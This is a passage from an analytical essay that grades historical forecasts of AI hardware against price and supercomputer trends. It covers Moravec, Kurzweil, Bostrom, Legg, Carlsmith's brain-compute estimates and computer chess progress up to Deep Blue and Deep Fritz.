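The figure for the desktop processor is based on each core completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, which is generous. At Epoch AI's price for AI chips at the end of 2025, $1,000 buys about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second, similar to the result for the graphics cards.

Adjusting for inflation makes the forecast look better, since $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025. In January 2025, NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, with a peak speed of 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. By this measure, Moravec's hardware date was right. However, the $1,999 covers only the card, and Moravec took his MIPS ratings from benchmark programs, which come closer than peak speeds to what ordinary software achieves. If real programs get half the peak speed, the date is one doubling later, or two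 to three years at the pace Epoch AI found for graphics chips.

The forecast fails on a strict count of instructions. Ordinary processors were about 200 times too slow in 2024, and closing that gap would take more than 11 years even if speeds doubled every 18 months. The distinction between instructions and operations mattered much less in 1998, when a typical instruction did about one operation. Graphics chips now apply each instruction to many numbers at once. This suits neural networks and Moravec's retina calculation, which repeats the same few steps at every point of an image. Counting operations on graphics chips is therefore fairer, though Moravec did not expect such chips to matter so much.

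In the 1998 commentary, the engineer Dan Clemmensen argued that cheap specialised hardware could bring human-level computing sooner than general-purpose machines. Moravec suggested in reply that such advantages might be fleeting, but graphics hardware, which he named as a good example, kept its advantage.

The 1988 target of 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000 was met in 2017 by the same count, 13 years ahead of Moravec's date of 2030. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls that forecast remarkably accurate, which is a fair description of the general idea but generous about the date.

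Memory did not keep up with processing speed. By the one-megabyte rule, a human-level machine needs 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, and 100 terabytes of ordinary computer memory cost about $1.2 million at retail in March 2026. A forecast based on memory would therefore still be waiting to be met, since no $1,000 machine has that much.

Moravec's budget also covered only the computer that runs the finished program. He expected manufacturers to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful and then copy the results into each robot, but his hardware date did not account for those machines' cost or speed.

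### What Moravec predicted for 2010

Later writers disagree about whether Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010. In Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a fictional dialogue about forecasts based on the brain, an imaginary Moravec projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Readers objected, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the passage that seems to be the source of the claim. In it, Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to match them by 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found a forecast in the book that a personal computer would have human-equivalent computing power in 40 years.

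The objectors are right about *Mind Children*. Moravec (1998) says in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that the book predicted humanlike performance on personal computers in forty years, which means 2028. (He remembers the price as $10,000 instead of $1,000, a difference of about five years at an 18-month doubling time.) The book's 2010 date was for a supercomputer, and that forecast came true early. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second.

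Ten years before *Mind Children*, Moravec had predicted intelligent machines by 2010 in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He divided the evolution of intelligence into three steps of about 300 million years each, from the first neuron to worms, then to simple vertebrates and then to humans. He thought technology was taking similar steps every thirty years, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. He concluded that "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010". That prediction failed, but it came from an analogy with evolution, so its failure is not evidence against the hardware calculation in *Mind Children*.

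In his other 1978 essay, Moravec made the bolder forecast that, if software kept pace with hardware, machines that think as well as people would begin to appear in about ten years. By 1998 he no longer expected the hardware and humanlike competence to arrive together. He forecast the hardware for the 2020s and the competence in about forty years, near 2038.

### The robot generations

Moravec made another prediction for 2010, about robots. His 1998 book *Robot* describes four generations of "universal" robots, which owners could program for many physical jobs. Each generation would last a decade and match the brain of a different animal.

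| Generation | Ability | Date in 1991 | Date in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Find its way around, like a lizard | 2000–2010 | from 2010 |
| Second | Learn from experience, like a mouse | 2010–2020 | from 2020 |
| Third | Imagine actions first, like a monkey | 2020–2030 | from 2030 |
| Fourth | Reason like a human | 2030–2040 | from 2040 |

His simplest near-term prediction, small home vacuum robots by 2005, did come true when iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002. The New York Times credits it with bringing robots into many people's homes. However, the first Roombas did not map their surroundings as Moravec intended, and mostly changed direction when they bumped into things. He also planned to build factory vehicles that could navigate unmapped areas by about 2000, but his company was still building them in 2004.

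The first universal robots did not arrive in 2010. In his 1991 essay, Moravec imagined them cleaning bathrooms, cooking meals from fresh ingredients and weeding lawns. *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that robotics executives thought their machines were close to being able to use door handles. Slow onboard computers are a poor explanation for this delay, because Moravec thought a first-generation robot needed a billion operations per second, which cost only $640 in 2000.

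Moravec gave each generation of robots ten years because he matched steadily rising computer power to the size of each animal's brain. By his figures, evolution was less even, taking 300 million years to get from insect-like to lizard-like complexity, then 150 million to a mouse, 70 million to a monkey and 50 million to a human. Dividing the years from 2000 to 2040 in the same proportions puts the lizard-like robot in 2021 instead of 2010, and the mouse-like one in 2032. He suspected this problem himself, writing that his schedule was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

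The order in which abilities arrived has been harder to predict than the timing. Gwern notes that language models write, code and reason well but remain physically incompetent, so abilities Moravec expected from his fourth generation of robots have arrived before a robot that can do the work of the first. Moravec did expect ordinary AI research to produce superhuman reasoning programs by the 2030s, but he thought these programs would need a robot's detailed model of its surroundings before they could combine reasoning with common sense. Language models have instead learned much of what they know from text.

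## Operations per dollar and the fastest computer: Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg

Three later forecasters kept Moravec's unit, operations per second, but disagreed by up to two decades about when hardware would match the brain. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2020. The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that the world's fastest computer would reach 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second between 2004 and 2024. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, extended the trend in the fastest computers without using a brain estimate. The dates for the fastest computers were right to within about three years. Kurzweil's date for $1,000 of hardware is probably about twenty years too early.

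### Kurzweil's $1,000 brain

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The rate of 200 is a maximum, because a neuron needs about five milliseconds to recover after it fires. The total is therefore what the brain would perform if every connection worked at its maximum rate all the time.

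His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* converts this estimate into a date. In 1997, about $2,000 bought chips for neural networks that did 2 billion connection calculations per second, one ten-millionth of the requirement. Kurzweil expected their speed to double every year, so 23 doublings would bring them to the required speed in 2020. An ordinary personal computer would take until 2025. He also expected $1,000 to buy the brain's 10¹⁵ bits of memory in 2023.

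In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lowered the requirement to 10¹⁶ and again gave 2025 as the date for ordinary processors. He argued that special chips, like those in video games, could do repetitive calculations at a thousandth of the cost, which would bring the date forward to about 2020.

Kurzweil always gave separate dates for the hardware and for AI. In an interview for Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that people broadly accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was more controversial. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans was also improving exponentially. In the 2005 book, he predicted good software models of human intelligence in the mid-2020s and a machine that passes the Turing test by the end of that decade. His date for AI has been 2029 since 1999. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor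 bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by then. Their rules call for two-hour interviews, so the 5- and 15-minute games that language models have won do not settle the bet.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his capability date of 2029 and his 2045 date for the "Singularity", when he expects people to merge with far more intelligent machines. But he cut his brain estimate 100-fold, to about 10¹⁴ operations per second, because neurons fire much less often than he had assumed. With hardware doubling every year, that cut brings the hardware date forward by almost seven years. The capability date did not move, so it cannot have depended much on the brain estimate.

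### Bostrom's two brain estimates

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gave a high and a low estimate of the brain's computing power. For the high estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal distinguishable from noise. His low estimate was Moravec's 10¹⁴.

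Moravec assumed that programs could imitate groups of about a thousand neurons instead of single ones, which would reduce the computing power needed. Bostrom objected that if nobody can work out how to do this without first building a whole artificial brain, the reduction would come too late to help build the first one.

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. With a doubling time of 12 or 18 months, the fastest computer would reach his low estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and his high estimate between 2015 and 2024. (The last two dates fit the unrounded high estimate of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.) Extra money would not speed this up much, since a machine only twice as fast cost the US government $94 million. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to computers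 this powerful.

Bostrom doubted that Moore's law could be used to predict much beyond 2012, which undermines both of his dates for the high estimate. His paper makes a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033, but in a 2008 postscript he put the probability of this at less than 50%.

For the software, he guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles by about 2012. He had little hope for backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, because it seemed to work badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and they did not need neuroscientists to work out the brain's principles first.

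### Legg's forecast without a brain estimate

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) plotted fifty years of the fastest computers' scores on LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. He extended the line to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to human-level AI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would still help with that search and make inefficient algorithms usable.

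Legg thought 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. The mean of his estimate was 2028, and he was 90% confident it would come between 2018 and 2036. He based these dates on his judgment of the research. Neuroscientists had told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. The cortex was harder to understand, but he expected machine learning to produce a substitute for it within ten years.

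The researcher Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other experts disagreed, and mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both AI and neuroscience had similar estimates, but admitted this was probably a biased sample.

Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he first formed these beliefs around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took two trends from the book, the growth of computing power and the growth of data. He expected them to give people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use both, and he expected developers in the 2020s to be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Because Legg drew on Kurzweil's book, his forecast of 2028 is not independent of Kurzweil's 2029, and their agreement is weak evidence for either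 date. But considering data alongside computing power is useful, because no hardware metric includes data.

In 2011 Legg also predicted that within eight years a single system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, mostly learned from data. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It could chat, describe pictures and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he still gives 2028 a 50% chance, but now for a more modest target, a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects the full range of human thinking, including new scientific theories, three to six years later.

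### The forecasts in one formula

The table applies the same formula to the hardware forecasts and includes Moravec's 1998 forecast for comparison. The doubling times for Kurzweil's 2005 forecast and Legg's forecast are inferred from their dates.

| Forecast | Required operations per second | Machine | Starting speed | Doubling time | Hardware date | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 10⁸ in 1998 | 18 months | 2028 | about 2025 |
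| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $2,000 of special chips | 2 × 10⁹ in 1997 | 12 months | 2020 | not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 10⁹ in 2005 | 10 months | 2025 | not yet |
| Bostrom, low | 10¹⁴ | Fastest computer | 1.5 × 10¹² in 1997 | 12 to 18 months | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, high | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | Fastest computer | 1.5 × 10¹² in 1997 | 12 to 18 months | 2015–2024 | 2020 |
| Legg, 2009 | 10¹⁸ (not a brain estimate) | Fastest computer | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ in 2009 | 13 months | 2020 | 2022 |

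Moravec's forecast and Bostrom's low forecast both use a requirement of 10¹⁴ operations per second. With the same doubling time of 18 months, their dates are still about twenty years apart, entirely because they assume different hardware budgets. Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* puts a good personal computer from around 2000 at 1,000 MIPS and the best supercomputer at 10 million MIPS, a 10,000-fold gap that takes 13 to 20 years to close.

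The brain estimate matters less here. Replacing Moravec's 10¹⁴ with Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ delays the $1,000 date by 11 years, from 2028 to 2039. Kurzweil's faster doubling time then moves it to 2025, the year he gave for an ordinary computer.

Each of these budgets suits a different question. Kurzweil had begun tracking technology to time his own inventions, so he needed to know what customers could afford. Bostrom wanted to know when superintelligence might first exist, which requires only one machine, however expensive. A forecaster who, like Moravec, expects AI to change the economy only when it is cheaper than people has good reason to use the smaller budget. The relevant budget for predicting when an ability will first appear is the most that anyone will spend.

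### How the hardware dates turned out

IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's low estimate in 2005 and Japan's Fugaku passed the high one in 2020. Both dates fell within his ranges. His allowance for AI researchers was also reasonable, since in 2016 NVIDIA began selling a machine for AI laboratories that did 1.7 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second and cost $129,000.

Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would do 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2009. The fastest computer that year ran at less than a tenth of this speed, and IBM's Sequoia reached it in 2012. If speeds had doubled every year from Bostrom's starting point, they would have reached the predicted level in late 2011, so Kurzweil's mistake was to expect growth faster than that.

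The American supercomputer Frontier reached Legg's 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, two years later than he predicted. Whether any computer has reached his 10²⁰ depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In late 2025 the fastest computer on LINPACK, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, was El Capitan, at 1.8 × 10¹⁸, 55 times too slow. But a hundred thousand NVIDIA H100 chips have a peak speed of about 10²⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic, and Elon Musk's company xAI assembled that many in 2024. LINPACK was a convenient measure of the fastest computers for decades, but it is no longer a good measure of the ones that train AI.

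The $1,000 forecasts were less accurate. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, 1/220 of Kurzweil's 1999 requirement. If price-performance keeps doubling every 2.07 years, Epoch AI's figure for typical research chips, the gap will close in about 2042, or about two years earlier if his budget is adjusted for inflation. Since 1997, his starting point, the speed a dollar buys has doubled roughly every 21 months instead of every 12. The memory forecast was further off, since 10¹⁵ bits still cost about 1,400 times his budget in March 2026.

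Kurzweil revised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and $1,000 bought that much in about 2025. His forecast is much more accurate by this estimate, but he chose the lower figure after most of the price history was known.

### Why they counted operations

Operations per second had the longest record. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, calls computation the most important example of his theory of exponential progress, partly because there is so much data on it. His price series begins with the machines that processed the 1890 US census, while transistor counts on chips go back only to the 1960s. Because operations per second can also be measured for mechanical calculators and vacuum tube machines, he could argue that growth would continue when engineers could no longer shrink transistors.

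Bostrom noted that the term "Moore's law" was ambiguous and proposed using it for computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Legg could use a benchmark that already ranked the world's fastest machines. The brain's operations per second were also easy to estimate from biology, by multiplying the number of synapses by how often each carries a signal.

Bostrom also considered memory and decided that speed was the tighter limit. Like Moravec, he assumed that computers have about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A synapse may store one byte, but in his estimate it carries 100 signals per second, so a computer fast enough to imitate the brain would have more memory than it needed. Memory would become the tighter limit if programmers could reduce the required speed by a factor of 1,000, as Moravec's estimate assumes, but Bostrom expected them to reduce the required memory too.

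The argument also depends on Moravec's ratio of memory to speed, which graphics cards no longer follow. They can meet Bostrom's speed requirement and still have far too little memory to store a byte for every synapse.

### Brain estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸

Kurzweil's and Bostrom's figures are near the middle of a wide range. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Much of the difference comes from how closely the forecaster wants to copy the brain. In the 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, a model of neurons exchanging spikes needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Adding the electrical behaviour within each neuron raises this to 10²², and adding its chemistry raises it to 10²⁵.

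Going from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second takes 23 doublings, which adds 25 years on their supercomputer price trend and 45 years on their retail price trend. On the supercomputer trend, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2019. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought less than a tenth of that.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts to narrow the range. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain on any task, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%.

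His main method adds up the brain's signals. He takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that each neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Working out whether each neuron should fire takes a similar amount of computation, and he judged that learning probably fits within the same range. The firing rate explains much of his disagreement with earlier forecasters. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 signals per second with 0.1 to 1 lowers Kurzweil's total from 2 × 10¹⁶ to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

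Carlsmith also checked Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina performs tasks such as anticipating motion and signaling that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this result little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

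He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would surely be enough, but can't learn the smallest sufficient number from the steel bridge. Similarly, a brain estimate can show that some amount of computing is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Some researchers think his figures are far too low. Dettmers (2015), for instance, argues that proteins inside neurons process information even when the neurons are not firing.

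The table applies these estimates to the price of AI chips at the end of 2025, with a doubling time of 2.07 years. It leaves out the cost of linking the chips together.

| Brain estimate in FLOP/s | Basis | Date for $1,000 | Date for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Lowest estimate in AI Impacts' survey | 2013 | already reached |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith: probably enough | 2033 | already reached |
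| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 2047 | already reached |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith: under 10% chance of needing more | 2074 | 2040 |
| 10²⁸ | Highest estimate in AI Impacts' survey | 2123 | 2088 |

Across the full range of estimates, the date when $1,000 buys enough hardware varies by 110 years. Carlsmith's work removes most of the later dates but still leaves decades of uncertainty. A budget of $100 million already buys enough hardware for his best guess, and would do so even if that guess were a hundred times too low.

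Carlsmith warned that affordable hardware did not mean such AI was close. At the price he gave for NVIDIA's V100 chip, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $100,000 in 2020, but nobody had software that could match a brain. Developers of neural networks create such software through training, which requires computing that Kurzweil and Bostrom, like Moravec, had left out of their hardware dates.

### How others graded Kurzweil

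*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also lists predictions for 2009 and 2019, so Kurzweil's judgment can be tested on more than two or three dates. He graded the 2009 list himself. Stuart Armstrong, who had reviewed AI forecasts with Sotala, organised independent gradings of both lists.

| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (another 12% "partially correct") |
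| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) gave the nine volunteers the statements in random order and asked them to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. They made 531 ratings. He counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, so predictions that came true a year or two late still counted. The Youtopia result is less reliable because those volunteers did not work through the statements in random order.

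Kurzweil's own score depends on generous readings. He marked as correct the prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers when he judged that most portable computers had no keyboard. In an earlier review he gave himself 102 out of 108. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses, including a training programme that charged executives $15,000 for nine days, depended on the credibility of his forecasts. The programmer Dan Luu notes that others, such as Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis, often repeat the 86% figure.

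The independent scores have problems too. They depend on how the text is divided into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction earned half marks. Many statements also depend on the same trend in computer prices, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Even so, 30% to 42% is a respectable result for specific ten-year predictions, though nobody has a good measure of what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored.

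Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were more accurate about devices than about what computers would be able to do. Of the first 18 he graded, all about computers, he rated only two as partly correct or worse. These were that people would create most text by dictation and that conversational interfaces would be everywhere, and both required computers to understand speech. His predictions of lighter machines, wireless connections and electronic memory were much more accurate.

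For 2019, the pattern partly reversed. Computers did not use carbon nanotubes, a $1,000 machine did not match his estimate of the brain's computing power, and electronic memory had not fully replaced spinning disks. The five statements that every grader called false were about virtual reality features such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. But as he had predicted, speech recognition and translation apps were good enough for everyday use, and neural networks were widely used. These abilities needed far less computing than he thought a brain did. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, for example, needs about one 250,000th of his 1999 estimate.

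## Chess and Go: search speed compared with playing strength

Forecasts about chess and Go are easier to test than most of the forecasts so far, which predicted abilities that nobody could measure on a scale. Chess and Go players have numerical ratings, and programmers recorded how fast their machines searched for moves. In a 1990 book, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted that fast search would produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, but it relied on neural networks, which were not part of Hsu's plan.

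### Why looking further ahead is expensive

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on until time runs out. Each move by one player is called a ply. The program scores the last position in every line, for example by counting one point for a pawn and three for a knight. It then works backwards, assuming both sides choose their best moves. Its search speed is the number of positions it examines per second.

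*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at 38, so each extra ply multiplies the work by 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this factor to about six by dropping a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than another the program has already examined. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu calculated that looking 12 plies ahead means examining about 10¹⁹ positions without pruning and 4 billion with it. Matching that reduction through faster hardware would take 31 doublings of speed, or 47 years at one doubling every 18 months.

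Chess ratings use the Elo scale. As Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. An average tournament player has a rating of around 1,500 and a grandmaster at least 2,500. In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply added about 200 points. If a ply costs six times as much work, then:

rating gain = 200 × log₆(new speed / old speed)

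Doubling the speed adds 77 points, whether the program goes from 1,000 to 2,000 positions per second or from 1 million to 2 million. Exponential growth in hardware therefore raises the rating by a steady amount each year, which is easy to extrapolate.

This relationship also explains why chess programmers adopted search speed as their measure. Many early researchers wanted programs to choose moves by human-like reasoning, but according to IEEE Spectrum they made little progress. In the late 1970s, David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University had a program that searched every line and played at a rating of about 1,400 to 1,600. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1,800 to 2,000. After that, programmers competed for faster machines.

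### What a doubling was worth

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes a 1970s experiment with Belle, a chess machine at Bell Laboratories. Versions of Belle that differed only in search depth played each other. Each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer above 2,000.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the best chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. The table converts these and other results into points per doubling.

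| Evidence | Points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Belle against itself, below 2,000 points | 77 |
| Rule the Deep Blue team used for planning | 60 |
| Chess programs from 1957 to 2019 | 73 |
| Chess programs on new test computers in 2008 | 0 to 30 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 74 |
| Go programs against themselves, middle of the range | about 100 |

The 2008 figure comes from a Swedish rating list that moved its programs to new computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. Grace subtracted the likely effects of the cores and the operating system, which left between 0 and 30 points for the doubling in speed. This estimate is rough, and a rule of thumb among chess programmers put the gain from a doubling at 60 points. In Go, too, repeated doublings added fewer and fewer points to the same program.

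A fixed program gains less from each doubling of search speed as it gets stronger, yet the historical record from 1957 to 2019 is close to a straight line. The most likely reason is that programmers kept improving the software, which made up for the smaller gains from speed.

### Forecasts of a computer champion

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | 1957 | 1967 |
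| Jim Adams, Association for Computing Machinery | by early 1990 | by 1994 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | "perhaps as soon as 1992" |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | 1998 |

Compute! (1990) reported Adams's forecast just after the world champion, Garry Kasparov, had beaten Deep Thought, which Hsu and fellow graduate students had built at Carnegie Mellon. In January 1988 Kasparov had erred in the opposite direction from Adams, saying that no computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought did so ten months later.

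Two sources give different accounts of how Kurzweil arrived at 1998. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he says he worked out how far ahead a champion-level program had to look and when special-purpose computers would be fast enough. *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002) describes a simpler method. Computers were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human stayed level, so he extended the computers' trend until it reached the human's rating. Deep Thought was rated 2,552 in 1990, about 350 points below Kasparov's record on the same scale. At 45 points a year, closing that gap takes almost eight years, which again gives 1998.

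The second method does not need a hardware metric. A trend in ratings already includes the effects of better software, as long as software keeps improving at the same pace. The success of Kurzweil's forecast therefore only partly supports hardware extrapolation.

Hsu and his colleagues relied much more on speed. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second, and they planned a successor that would examine a billion. By the formula above, a thousandfold increase adds 3.9 plies, or about 770 points. They estimated a gain of 800 points, to a rating of 3,400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record. Kasparov conceded that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, but not him or his rival Anatoly Karpov.

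In a commentary translated by Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, the French chess writer Pierre Nolot pointed out that a machine rated 3,400 would win almost every game against Kasparov, yet Hsu's team predicted that speed alone would produce only a serious challenge to him. Hsu replied in the same discussion that the 3,400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it. The Belle experiment had already given them good reason for doubt by showing smaller gains above 2,000 points.

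### Deep Blue

Hsu and two of his colleagues moved to IBM, where they took until 1996 to complete the successor. Its first version had 216 chess chips, searched 50 to 100 million positions per second and lost to Kasparov 4–2. The improved version, with 480 chips, won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine averaged 126 million positions per second in longer searches during that match, with a maximum sustained speed of 330 million. Most people quote a figure of 200 million. A three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about 12 plies and followed some lines much further.

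The machine was five years late and still had not reached its planned speed. Together, the chips could in theory examine more than a billion positions per second, but they lost most of this speed to communication and uneven sharing of the work.

The rating forecast was also too high. At 126 to 200 million positions per second, the formula puts Deep Blue about 570 to 620 points above Deep Thought's 2,600, or at roughly 3,200. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 against a 2,900 player corresponds to a rating of about 2,960. Six games are far too few for an exact rating, but a machine rated 3,200 would score about 5 out of 6 on average against the same player.

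Extra speed was a secondary change between the two matches. The 1997 machine searched at most two and a half times as fast as the first version, which is worth up to 80 rating points by the team's own rule. The score improved by the equivalent of about 180 points, although that estimate rests on only 12 games. Campbell and colleagues had concluded after the first match that the search was good enough. They spent most of the following year on the evaluation function, which scores positions, and increased the number of chess features it recognised from about 6,400 to over 8,000.

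Positions per second is useful only for comparing machines that search in similar ways. Kasparov (2017) estimated that he examined two or three positions per second, so Deep Blue was nearly 100 million times faster, yet the match was close. Nobody could have predicted from a champion's search speed how fast a machine needed to be to compete with him. Hsu's team could estimate the required speed because they had years of results from slower machines of the same kind.

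### How much came from hardware?

Two studies appear to disagree about the share of progress that came from hardware. Grace found that chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, and that hardware probably accounted for about half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings. In their data, each tenfold increase in computing power corresponded to 242 points. Computing power grew by 38% a year, which accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year.

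The 88% figure probably overstates hardware's effect. Programs that ran on faster computers were usually also newer and better written, so a comparison across sixty years counts software improvements as part of that effect. As Thompson and colleagues argue, engineers' experiments have already shown that more computing improves performance, but those experiments do not show how much of the historical rise would have happened if the programs had stayed the same.

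A better approach is to change one thing at a time. Slate and Atkin ran the same program on a faster computer and gained roughly 400 points. Grace reports that Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than the program's 2006 version on equivalent hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 100-megahertz PC from 1994. With better software, a PC could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him.

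The measured value of better software also depends on the hardware used in the test. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches between an old program and a new one. The first runs the old program on the hardware of its time and measures how little computing the new program needs to beat it. The second runs the new program on modern hardware and measures how much computing the old program needs to catch up. In an invented example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware's computing power, while the old program needs 10,000 times that of the new hardware. The software advance is then worth a factor of 100 in the first match and 10,000 in the second, because programmers design new programs for the speed of new machines. Attributing about half of the progress to software is a reasonable summary of the long-run trend in chess, but forecasters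 can't assume the same share elsewhere.

In 2002 the program Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 2.5 million positions per second, an eightieth of Deep Blue's usual figure. By the Deep Blue team's rule, the lower speed should have made it 380 points weaker. Kurzweil attributed its performance to better pruning, in an essay quoted in Tueschen's *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess* (2003). Tueschen objected that the match was a commercial show whose result meant nothing. Eight exhibition games are weak evidence of equal strength, but a program 380 points weaker than Deep Blue would probably not have drawn the match.

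### Hsu's forecast for Go

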